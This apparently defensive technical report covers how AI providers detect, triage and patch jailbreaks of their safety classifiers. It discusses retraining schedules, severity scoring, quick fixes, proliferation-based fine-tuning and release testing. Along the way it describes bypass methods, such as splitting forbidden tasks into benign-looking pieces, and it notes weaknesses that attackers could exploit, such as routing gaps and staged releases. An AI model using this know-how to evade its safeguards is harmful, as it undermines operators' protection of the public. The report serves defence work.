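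For a single decision, Katz recommends retraining when the probability of a real change exceeds the cost of an unnecessary run divided by the cost of missing the change. If a suspected new technique would cost 10,000 dollars a day and the next scheduled run is five days away, missing it would cost 50,000 dollars. An extra run at 20,000 dollars is worthwhile if the probability exceeds 40%. Katz suggests doubling and halving each cost to see whether the decision changes. For example, halving the daily loss to 5,000 dollars raises the threshold to 80%, and it might then be worth waiting for better evidence.

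### Ten months of jailbreaks

None of those tests used jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues did, and their JailbreaksOverTime dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Because AI companies don't publish their traffic, the researchers had to estimate how popular each jailbreak was over time. They used JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them:

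1. They collected 188 archived copies of the site's data and found 76 suitable jailbreaks.
2. They calculated each jailbreak's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), filling the gaps between copies with straight lines. They treated the day on which a jailbreak received the most net votes as its first appearance.
3. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random. Half the draws, on average, represented novices, who choose in proportion to net votes. The other half represented experienced users, who follow trends and choose in proportion to how fast the votes are rising.
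4. They combined each jailbreak with a different harmful request.

This produced 3,000 jailbreak prompts. Another 900 came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the harmless prompts came from WildChat.

Piet and colleagues trained a classifier with three billion parameters on the first month. Without retraining, its false-negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then tried retraining it every week, either with correct labels for all of the previous week's prompts or by self-training, in which the current version labels the new prompts and the next version learns from those labels. The true-positive rates for the nine months were:

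| Method | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with self-training | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, retraining cut missed attacks from 42 to 3 per 1,000, and self-training achieved this without any human labels after the first month. Monthly retraining did just as well on the final month of data alone.

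### When self-training needs a short interval

The results were worse when the first classifier had only one week of human-labelled data. Self-training then couldn't reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the researchers compared retraining intervals at higher rates.

| False-positive rate | Method | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No retraining | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
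| 1% | Human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 1% | Self-training | 97.5% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| 0.3% | No retraining | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 0.3% | Human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| 0.3% | Self-training | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |

With human labels, retraining every two months was almost as good as retraining weekly. Self-training got worse as the interval grew, because each version labeled prompts that had drifted further from its training data. At a 1% false-positive rate, self-training did worse than not retraining, whatever the interval.

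Piet and colleagues ran each of these tests only once. In the main experiment, which they repeated ten times, the uncertainty for the classifier without retraining was about two percentage points. The small differences among the self-training results could therefore be noise, but the advantage of human labels at the 0.3% rate is probably real.

How much self-training helps also depends on the quality of the classifier. With TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, it raised the true-positive rate only from 93.5% to 94.6% at 1% false positives, while human labels raised it to 99.7%. When the researchers kept the larger language model fixed and trained only a final layer on top of it, self-training lowered the rate from 96.4% to 95.6%, while human labels raised it to 99.9%.

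### How self-training fails

Self-training works when an attack changes gradually, because the current classifier can still label this week's version correctly. The next classifier is trained on those labels and can then recognise a slightly different version the week after.

Self-training fails when an attack is unlike anything in the training data. Piet and colleagues' classifier missed about nine in ten AutoDAN and GCG prompts, so if 1,000 of them arrived in a week, self-training would label roughly 900 harmless. The next version would learn to let them through with greater confidence, and later versions would repeat the mistake. More frequent retraining would speed this up. Breaking the cycle requires labels from another source, such as human reviewers, and active monitoring can help find examples to label.

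Self-training is also less reliable when attacks are rare. In JailbreaksOverTime, about one prompt in six is a jailbreak, so at a 0.1% false-positive rate, more than 99% of the prompts the classifier labels as attacks are attacks. On the imagined service, where attacks are rarer, the figure is only 9%, so self-training would teach the next classifier to treat many harmless requests as attacks. People would need to check the attack labels before training, which would remove much of the saving.

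The dataset is also easier than live traffic in other ways. Its 3,000 simulated prompts come from only 76 jailbreaks, each appearing about 40 times on average, so much of the text in any week is familiar apart from the harmful request. All the attacks fit in a single message, and nearly all are general-purpose jailbreaks written by people. The attackers don't know about the classifier or respond to its updates. The newest prompts are three years old. The comparison also used complete human labels that arrived before the next weekly run, so it doesn't show what retraining achieves with a label lag of 8 days.

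These limits make the study weak evidence that a company can do without human labels. It better supports retraining in general, because even slow drift among well-known jailbreaks made a fixed classifier miss many more of them.

### Forgetting old attacks

The quickest way to update a classifier is to continue training the live version on new examples only. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the new training changes parameters that the classifier uses for older examples.

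Yang and colleagues measured the effect on a small classifier by updating it with one kind of jailbreak at a time and then testing it on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts. When training changed all the parameters, the median F1 score on the ordinary prompts was 80%. With LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones, it was 85%, about the same as before the update. With either method, the updated classifier typically caught every test example of the new jailbreak, though in LoRA's worst case it caught 90% of them.

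In another test, a single classifier was updated with ten kinds of jailbreak in succession, and it stopped 100% of each kind when tested right after that kind's update. This doesn't show whether later updates made it worse at stopping the earlier kinds.

Sangfor avoids the problem by training each new version from the base language model on all the data it has kept. By the sixth update, the F1 score on each of the five earlier threats was within 0.6 percentage points of its value when the classifier first learned that threat. Starting from the base model also means that the next version doesn't inherit the effects of a bad update.

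*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes training a separate classifier for each new threat and leaving the existing ones unchanged. A router sends each input to the relevant classifier, so only the router needs updating. This protects the older classifiers from forgetting, but an attack can still get through if the router sends it to the wrong classifier.

### Growing training sets

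Retraining on all past data becomes more expensive as data accumulates. Piet and colleagues did this each week and warn that it could become too costly over several years. If every week adds the same amount of data, the 52nd run processes 52 times as much as the first, and all 52 runs process 1,378 weeks' worth. Training only on the latest 12 weeks would reduce that total to 558.

Sangfor limits the growth by discarding some new examples before training. For each threat, its software generates about 4,000 examples and the live classifier scores them. The software keeps every example that the classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and adds a smaller number of easy ones. For the gambling threat, this left 2,740 examples and gave an F1 score of 98.6%, compared with 97.3% for the full 4,000. Keeping only the difficult examples lowered the score to 90.1%. Piet and colleagues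 also got worse results when they retrained on only the most uncertain prompts, so an operator who discards examples to reduce computation should keep some easy ones.

Even so, the training set grows quickly. Sangfor keeps 2,000 to 2,800 examples per threat, and at 14 threats every two months that adds about 170,000 to 235,000 a year. If the company also keeps the roughly 200,000 examples used to train its initial classifier, the set would roughly double in a year, and the six-hour training time might double too. In the cost model, the best interval rises with the square root of the cost of a run, so doubling that cost lengthens the best interval by about 40%.

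Dropping old data reduces computation but can make the classifier worse at detecting old attacks that later return. Because attacks are rare, a company can keep all the confirmed ones and save space by keeping only a sample of the harmless requests. The sample should cover the same periods as the attacks, as it would in a fair test.

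## Responding to a new attack between scheduled retrainings

In the worked example, the company notices an attack on day 5, but the retrained classifier doesn't go live until day 14. A temporary fix can cover part of those nine days. If the attack is used 10 times a day at first and use doubles every 3 days, a fix that goes live on day 6 and blocks every attempt cuts total use from about 1,060 to 130. A fix that blocks half the attempts cuts it to about 590.

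The second figure assumes that people give up after one failure. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, somebody who tries five times has a 97% chance of getting through at least once. A fix on day 6 also comes two days before the company has a trustworthy label, so it has to be based on a provisional judgement.

### Which attacks cannot wait

Emergency work takes engineers away from the regular schedule, and most quick fixes block some harmless requests. The company therefore needs a way to decide which attacks justify one. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, in which reviewers score each jailbreak on four axes:

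| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | adds nothing to the attacker's existing tools | gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | works on a single software flaw | works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | needs skilled prompting and many retries | works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | already public |

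The scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational, for any jailbreak with no capability gain), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single very dangerous output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, and a weakness that will take a long time to fix. Reviewers may also raise the level if a jailbreak is worse in combination with others that haven't been fixed. This discretion matters because adding up scores can underrate a dangerous attack. For example, an attack that gives experts a powerful new capability scores low on two of the four axes if it takes great skill to use and only a few people know about it.

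Scores also go out of date. An attack's discoverability score can rise from zero to the maximum on the day somebody posts the method. The Russian-language guide to bypassing Claude Opus made its methods easy to find in March 2026, and the tool that followed in June made them easier to use. An operator should rescore an open attack whenever news of it spreads.

Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of attack as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Few attacks will meet that description, and those that do will already have caused harm. Anthropic is also creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The announcement gives no deadlines for less severe attacks. Because confirmation takes time, it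 may be better to apply a reversible fix first and remove it if the attack turns out to be minor.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, considers severity, how much work each possible response would take and how it would affect legitimate users. According to the report, adjusting the existing classifiers often takes 1 to 10 days, while an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may need weeks or months of work on a new defence. In the second case, the company needs a temporary fix that its customers can tolerate for months.

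### Who judges the severity

The company that has to fix a jailbreak usually also decides how serious it is. Gleave criticises this arrangement in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. He runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. He says that companies listen to its reports but dispute the severity, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

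CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes a permanent process in which two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. They would then assess the risk, share the information within the government and decide when it is safe to publish. Testing across the industry is useful because jailbreaks often transfer between models. For example, the "Inception" jailbreak in CERT's 2025 note worked on eight services.

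CNAS also suggests four axes for rating jailbreaks. Universality, unlocks (how dangerous the released content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the method) largely overlap with Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, has no counterpart in Anthropic's scale. It measures how long a jailbreak keeps working, whether for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task that an AI agent carries out by itself. A jailbreak that stops working after one answer is far less useful for a break-in that takes an agent hundreds of steps.

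*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, proposed a rating system modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. A shared scale won't settle every dispute. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 identified under the bypass Amazon reported. This implies little capability gain, yet the government restricted the model.

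### The available fixes

The table lists the main options. The fine-tuning time comes from Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, and the other times are rough estimates. None includes release time.

| Fix | Time to prepare | What it can stop | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the feature or model | minutes | every attack on it | legitimate users lose it too |
| Lower the threshold | minutes | attacks that already score just below it | blocks more harmless requests |
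| Add a pattern filter | hours | close copies of a known prompt | easy to evade |
| Change a written policy | hours | content that the policy can describe | needs a classifier that reads policies, which uses more computing |
| Fine-tune on proliferated examples | 1.5 to 3 hours | the technique and many variants | can block more harmless requests on related topics |
| Generate new training data from rewritten rules | a day or more | whole categories of harm | may miss disguises that the generated data doesn't contain |

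A company can use several of these responses in turn. It might add a pattern filter in the first hour, fine-tune the classifier by the next day, and remove the filter once the new version is live. Each temporary fix needs an expiry date, because otherwise old filters accumulate and keep blocking harmless requests after people forget why they were added.

### Pattern filters and thresholds

A pattern filter blocks requests that contain particular text, such as a paragraph copied from a forum post. Before deploying it, engineers can run it over stored traffic to count how many harmless requests it would have blocked. The filter works only while most users copy the attack word for word, because a copied paragraph is easy to change.

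Operators can lower the threshold without knowing the attack's wording, but this helps only if the classifier already gives the attack a somewhat raised score. Yang and colleagues found that Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts, but 50%, 20% and 12% under three disguises absent from its training. For some attacks, no acceptable threshold would be low enough. Piet and colleagues' classifier missed most prompts from two unfamiliar attack families even at a false-positive rate of 1%, ten times that of the imagined service.

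If the service lowers its blocking threshold between day 6 and day 14, doubling its false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, it blocks about 80,000 more harmless requests. If the lower threshold stops every use of the new attack, it prevents about 930 uses, with about 86 additional harmless requests blocked for each use prevented. Applying the lower threshold only to requests on the affected topic would block considerably fewer harmless requests.

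In a two-stage system, the company can instead lower the threshold for sending requests to the second classifier. This mostly increases computation rather than refusals. Cunningham and colleagues' production system sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so doubling that share would roughly double the computation that stage uses. The change helps only if the second classifier can recognise the attack. Even then, a request can still get through if the first stage rates it as very safe, because that stage contributes 55% of the final score in their system.

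### The safety margin

Anthropic makes the same adjustment in advance by keeping a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. In cybersecurity, this band consists largely of what Anthropic calls low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic blocks a large fraction of these requests even though it doesn't consider the category very concerning.

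The margin makes jailbreaks less useful because many disguises make a request look only somewhat safer. Suppose a disguise lowers a harmful request's score from 0.9 to 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 lets the request through, while a threshold of 0.5 still blocks it. A weak jailbreak may let through only requests from the margin, which are unlikely to do harm. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 in this minor category. A stronger jailbreak can get past the margin and unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

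A wide margin disrupts users less when they still get an answer, as they do when Fable 5's blocked cybersecurity requests go to a weaker model. This fallback also makes it easier to widen the margin temporarily during an attack.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

An ordinary classifier learns its rules from labelled examples, so changing a rule means retraining it. A policy-reading classifier receives the rules as text with each item it judges, so engineers can change a rule by editing the text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models that anyone can download, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each reasons through the policy and returns a decision with an explanation, which helps engineers see why a new rule is failing.

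OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and says it can change a policy there faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it launches a model, it often starts with strict policies, which act much like a safety margin, and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks.

The drawback is that safety reasoning takes a lot of computing, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches. To limit this, the company has small classifiers pick out the content on sensitive topics and runs the larger model only on that. An attack that the small classifiers miss never reaches the larger model, so rewriting the policy won't stop it. To avoid making users wait, OpenAI sometimes runs the check in parallel with the reply and intervenes if it finds something unsafe, but the user may have read part of the answer by then.

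OpenAI found that policy-reading classifiers can also be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels, especially on complex risks. A company could use the policy-reading model for the first few days and have it label examples for a smaller classifier that takes over later. People would still need to check a sample of those labels.

Another way to avoid retraining is to keep known attacks in a database that the defence consults. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers weekly or monthly. It adds prompts and replies from the datasets to its database, along with a summary of each attack strategy it finds in the papers. It relies on published work, so it can't respond to an attack that only the operator has seen unless somebody adds the examples by hand. It also uses a dataset's popularity as a sign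 of quality, which puts new datasets at a disadvantage.

### Withdrawing a feature or model

Withdrawing a model works even if nobody understands the attack. CNAS lists identity checks as a less drastic step to take before cutting off public access. A company can also disable only the affected feature, such as an agent's ability to run code, or keep the model available only to customers it has already vetted. These options are quick only if the company has prepared them. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and suspended the model for everyone.

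### Training data from rewritten rules

Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's first six updates covered three jailbreak techniques and three categories of harm that its classifier had not addressed. Rewriting the rules can address a new category of harm more directly than collecting attacks.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are based on a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of allowing college chemistry homework but not the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. A language model generates harmful and harmless examples from the rules, and engineers train the classifier on them. To cover a new threat, they change the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

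This method doesn't require anyone to have seen an attack, and it produces harmless examples close to the new boundary as well as harmful ones. The resulting classifier takes less compute to run than one that reads the policy every time. But the generated data may not include a new disguise, even if the rules correctly describe the harm behind it, so engineers usually need at least one real example to teach the classifier that disguise.

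### The Rapid Response experiment

In 2024, Peng and colleagues tested how much a defence can learn from one example. They used six families of jailbreak and created a modified version of each to represent attackers who adapt their methods. For each family, one set of 100 harmful requests supplied examples for training, a second tested the original attack and a third tested the modified version. No request appeared in more than one set.

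All five defences used proliferation, in which a language model turns an observed jailbreak into many similar training examples. The process had four steps:

1. The researchers gave a language model one successful jailbreak and a different harmful request.
2. The model summarised the jailbreak's strategy and wrote a prompt in the same style for the new request.
3. They repeated this 1,000 times for each attack family, using a range of harmful requests.
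4. They gave the results to each defence, along with harmless prompts from WildChat.

The researchers then attacked GPT-4o and two smaller models, each protected by an input classifier. The results below are for one observed example per attack family.

| Defence | How it uses the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | trains the input classifier on them | attack success fell more than 240-fold on the original attacks and more than 15-fold on the modified ones |
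| Pattern filter | a language model writes text patterns that match them | more than 15-fold reduction on the original attacks, but much weaker on modified ones |
| Embedding classifier | trains a simple classifier on numerical representations of prompts | much weaker on modified attacks |
| Examples in context | shows the input classifier the five most similar examples | held up better on modified attacks than the pattern filter |
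| Defensive text | adds protective wording to the user's prompt | sometimes did better on modified attacks than on the original ones |

After fine-tuning, the researchers set the classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate unchanged, so the improvement didn't come from blocking more requests.

With fine-tuning, generating 1,000 proliferation attempts per family cut the average success rate across the original and modified attacks from 12% to about 1.3%. Without proliferation, the researchers repeated the observed example until the training set was equally large, so the gain came from variety rather than extra training. Proliferation only roughly halved attack success against pattern filters and embedding classifiers. Using the most capable language model to write the examples instead of the least capable one cut attack success by about 40%, although the improvement wasn't steady from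 one model to the next.

The researchers chose the experiment's modified attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep trying until something gets past the new classifier. The researchers also assumed that the company could recognise successful jailbreaks after the fact, so the results exclude the time needed for detection and labelling, which is 8 days in the worked example.

The harmless prompts were also easy to classify. Moderation tools had already removed inappropriate content from WildChat, probably including many of the borderline requests that a classifier is most likely to block wrongly. Peng and colleagues add that fine-tuning on WildChat may have helped the classifier avoid refusing other WildChat prompts. An operator should also measure false positives on harmless requests about the same topic as the attack.

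### From the benchmark to working systems

Anthropic later tried proliferation on about 16,000 prompts written by people who had attacked one of its earlier classifier systems. According to its 2025 safeguards report, engineers split the prompts into an earlier and a later half and trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the earlier half. Attack success on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date makes this a fairer test than a random split, but the people who wrote the later prompts were not attacking the updated classifier, so they could not adapt to it.

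The update raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks it can lower this rate by generating more harmless biology examples. Proliferation may also let attackers influence the training data, as *Rapid Poison* (2026) demonstrates.

Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, but deploying it could take days. If deployment takes two days, halving the training time would shorten the whole process by less than 1%. A company that wants to respond faster should speed up deployment first.

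OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for an AI agent that operates a web browser. The agent is vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and emails. OpenAI trained a language model to find such attacks by repeatedly testing them in a simulator and revising them. The model can use records of the agent's reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders, which gives the company an advantage over real attackers.

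When the search found a new class of attack, OpenAI trained the agent against it and released the updated version to all Atlas users. It also uses the findings to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. This can close a gap before anyone exploits it, leaving no exposure window. But OpenAI doesn't report how long each cycle takes or how much attack success falls, so its results are hard to compare with Anthropic's.

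*DARWIN* (2026) continuously trains a separate classifier on new jailbreaks generated by another program. On nine safety benchmarks, the classifier caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts, more than any other classifier in the comparison. Those benchmarks are fixed collections, so the figure doesn't show how the classifier would do against attackers who adapt to its updates.

### How often new attacks appear

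A company can also reduce exposure by making successful attacks rarer. Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response because attackers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release. Since then, some defences have become much harder to break. Cunningham and colleagues' results for four versions of Anthropic's classifiers are below. In these results, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

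| System | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The system adds about 1% to the cost of running the main model, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's original classifiers.

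The reduction in computation is well established, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the rate of discovery for the separate classifiers, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme later found several, using automated tools and considerable effort.

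Other tests show how much the result depends on the attacker's skill. In an earlier public challenge, 339 people got past Anthropic's classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four of them got past the classifiers on all eight, after an average of 50 hours each. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) usually needs much less time. For biological misuse, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. AISI still broke every system it tested.

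Protection also varies by type of misuse and by model. Davies, of AISI, says that jailbreaking one model took 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and he attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test.

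CNAS cites Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5, which says that AISI's experts developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Strong classifiers reduce the number of people who can find a jailbreak, but a company still needs a plan for the jailbreaks those people find.

### Faster response or stronger classifiers

A simple model shows how the two approaches combine. Suppose new working attacks appear at random, on average once every m days, and each stays open for an average of W days. The share of time during which at least one is open is

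1 − e^(−W/m)

Halving the exposure window has the same effect as making new attacks half as frequent.

| Average time between new attacks | 14-day window | 7-day window | 5-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 39% | 22% | 16% |
| 56 days | 22% | 12% | 9% |
| 112 days | 12% | 6% | 4% |

The last column represents a company that takes 5 days to notice an attack and then blocks it instantly. Even this company is exposed 16% of the time if a new attack appears every 28 days. To get below that, it has to detect attacks sooner or make them rarer.

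In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expects that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If one appeared every 28 days, each could stay available for an average of about 6 days to meet the one-in-five limit, or about 3 days to meet the one-in-ten limit. Because these jailbreaks are public, they should be relatively quick to detect. The estimate is much less informative about jailbreaks that people keep secret.

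Anthropic accepts some exposure because it expects a non-expert building a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. An attacker would have to find another jailbreak each time the company closed one, which takes time and increases the risk of discovery. Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work against this kind of threat. They also say it would help if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-intentioned and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers, because their reports would then reveal the attacks that developers need to block.

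Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker if an attacker needs only a small amount of guidance. Against such an attacker, a wide safety margin and classifiers that stop the first attempt help more than faster retraining.

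## Testing and releasing an updated classifier

In the worked example, testing and release take 2 days, and the attack keeps working until both are done. But releasing without tests would be risky, because a retrained classifier can start blocking thousands of harmless requests or stop catching attacks that the old one caught.

The table divides the two days among seven steps. The times are imagined, for a company that has automated most of its tests.

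| Step | What it checks | Time added to the exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New attack and variants | whether the fix works | 1 hour |
| 2. Earlier attacks | whether the classifier has forgotten any | 1 hour |
| 3. Harmless requests by subject and language | whether it blocks too much | 3 hours |
| 4. Threshold recalibration | whether the old threshold still suits the new scores | 1 hour |
| 5. Silent run | how it would treat live traffic | 24 hours |
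| 6. Staged release | how it treats real users | 18 hours |
| 7. Rollback | nothing, but it undoes a bad release | none, unless the company needs it |

Running the first three steps at the same time would save 2 hours. The silent run and the staged release take 42 of the 48 hours, so most of the possible savings are there. Checks for poisoned examples should come before training.

### Attacks, new and old

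For the first test, engineers need attack examples that they kept out of the training data, including reworded versions and versions with other harmful requests. If the classifier stops all 300 of 300 independent examples, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks get through. Even 1% can be too many, since somebody who makes 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

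Attackers adapt, so testing a classifier on a fixed list of examples isn't enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, describes a test in which a language model plays the attacker. The attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times, is told which calls the classifier blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program checks whether the attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5. Anthropic had removed two tasks and added seven since its previous report, so it retested the older models on the new set. Otherwise, a change in the score could have come from the tasks rather than the classifier.

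Human testers found a weakness that is hard to fix by retraining. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1. In ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked like defensive or educational work, which the rules allow. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, always with help from a less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well alone. But Fable 5.1 passes blocked requests to a weaker model, so a company with such a fallback should test the two models together.

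The second test reruns every stored attack. Engineers should check the results for each technique separately, because the average can improve even when an old jailbreak starts working again. This happens, for example, if the new version catches 200 more examples of a popular jailbreak but now misses all 20 examples of an older one. A list of the prompts that the previous version caught and the new one misses makes such losses easy to find.

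### How much harmless data a test needs

The 3/n rule for random audits also applies here: if a classifier blocks none of n harmless examples, its false-positive rate is probably below 3/n. With a false-positive rate of r, the chance of no blocks in n independent examples is (1 − r)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives the sample size for 95% confidence:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

A limit of 0.1% therefore takes 3,000 examples, and a limit of 0.05%, the refusal rate of Anthropic's production system, takes 6,000. The company needs more examples if the classifier blocks some of them:

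| Harmless examples blocked | Sample needed for a 0.1% limit | Sample needed for a 0.05% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 21,000 |

A test with the smallest sample will reject many good classifiers. A classifier whose true rate of wrongful blocks is 0.05% has only a 22% chance of making none in 3,000 examples. With 30,000 examples, the company can accept up to 20 wrongful blocks and still conclude that the rate is below 0.1%, so the same classifier passes 92% of the time.

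The calculation assumes that the examples are independent, so 3,000 requests from 30 customers provide less evidence than 3,000 that each come from a different customer. It also assumes that the examples are new to the classifier. If engineers find two wrongful blocks, retrain to remove them and test on the same examples again, a perfect result is very weak evidence of how the classifier will handle new requests.

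Testing both versions on the same requests makes small changes easier to detect. If the old version blocks 100 of 100,000 harmless requests and the new one blocks 110, the difference could easily be chance. But if 95 of the blocked requests are the same, the new version alone blocks 15 others and the old version alone blocks 5. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time.

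### Rare subjects and languages

A low average can hide a subject in which the classifier blocks almost everything. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they stopped nearly all biology questions. Some security professionals also had trouble. According to longform.social, when Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, first tested the system, it sent routine incident-response and forensic work to the weaker model.

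Suppose 0.5% of harmless requests concern biology and a new version wrongly blocks 2% of those. A random sample of 3,000 harmless requests would contain about 15 biology questions, and there is a 74% chance that the classifier would block none of them. A separate sample of 3,000 harmless biology questions would reveal about 60 wrongful blocks. The company would have to collect about 600,000 harmless requests to find 3,000 biology questions by random sampling.

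Anthropic's published rules for its cybersecurity classifiers are a useful guide to choosing subjects. They list 14 kinds of harmless work, including debugging, log analysis and security training. Testing each kind against a 0.1% limit takes 42,000 examples in total, or 294,000 in seven languages. A company that can't label that many could accept a 1% limit for each combination of subject and language, which takes 300 examples per combination and 29,400 in total. It can also reuse examples in later releases if engineers neither train on them nor adjust the classifier to pass them.

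A test for wrongful blocks has to include the classifier. Anthropic tests its models on harmless but sensitive requests in seven languages, and Fable 5.1 refused 0% of them when it had no product instructions. That test left out Anthropic's extra production safeguards, so it did not measure wrongful blocks by a classifier. For its cybersecurity classifier, the company sampled traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Using other models' traffic is sensible because people may stop sending requests that a strict classifier keeps blocking.

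### Recalibrating the threshold

A retrained classifier may give all requests slightly higher or lower scores than before, which changes the false-positive rate at the old threshold. Engineers can choose a new threshold from recent unlabeled traffic because attacks are rare. On the imagined service, a random million requests contain about 100 attacks. If nearly all of these get high scores, a threshold that blocks the 1,100 highest-scoring requests will block about 1,000 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

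This estimate has a random error of about 3%. A threshold chosen from only 3,000 harmless examples would depend on the three highest scores. Engineers should then measure the error rates on separate data. They can apply the new threshold to the scores saved from the first three tests, which takes minutes because the classifier doesn't have to run again.

### The silent run and the staged release

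In a silent run, the new version scores live traffic while the old one still decides what to block. Running it for a full day covers users in every time zone and the automated jobs that customers run at night. Reviewers read a sample of the requests on which the two versions disagree. If the false-positive rate had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the imagined service's records for the day would show about 10,000 additional would-be blocks before any user was affected.

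The silent run shows less about which existing blocks the new version would remove, because a blocked request has no reply for a new output or exchange classifier to score.

A staged release might apply the new version to 10% of accounts for 6 hours, to half for the next 12, and then to all of them. If attackers are spread evenly over the accounts, the new version stops about a third of their attempts during those 18 hours. An attacker with several accounts can look for one that still has the old version. Assigning versions request by request would be worse, because anyone could get the old version by resending the same prompt.

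The first stage is a good test for over-blocking but a poor one for missed attacks. In 6 hours, the new version handles about 250,000 requests and should wrongly block about 250 of them, so engineers will notice if it blocks 500. The same traffic contains only about 25 attacks, which is too few to reliably estimate the share it misses.

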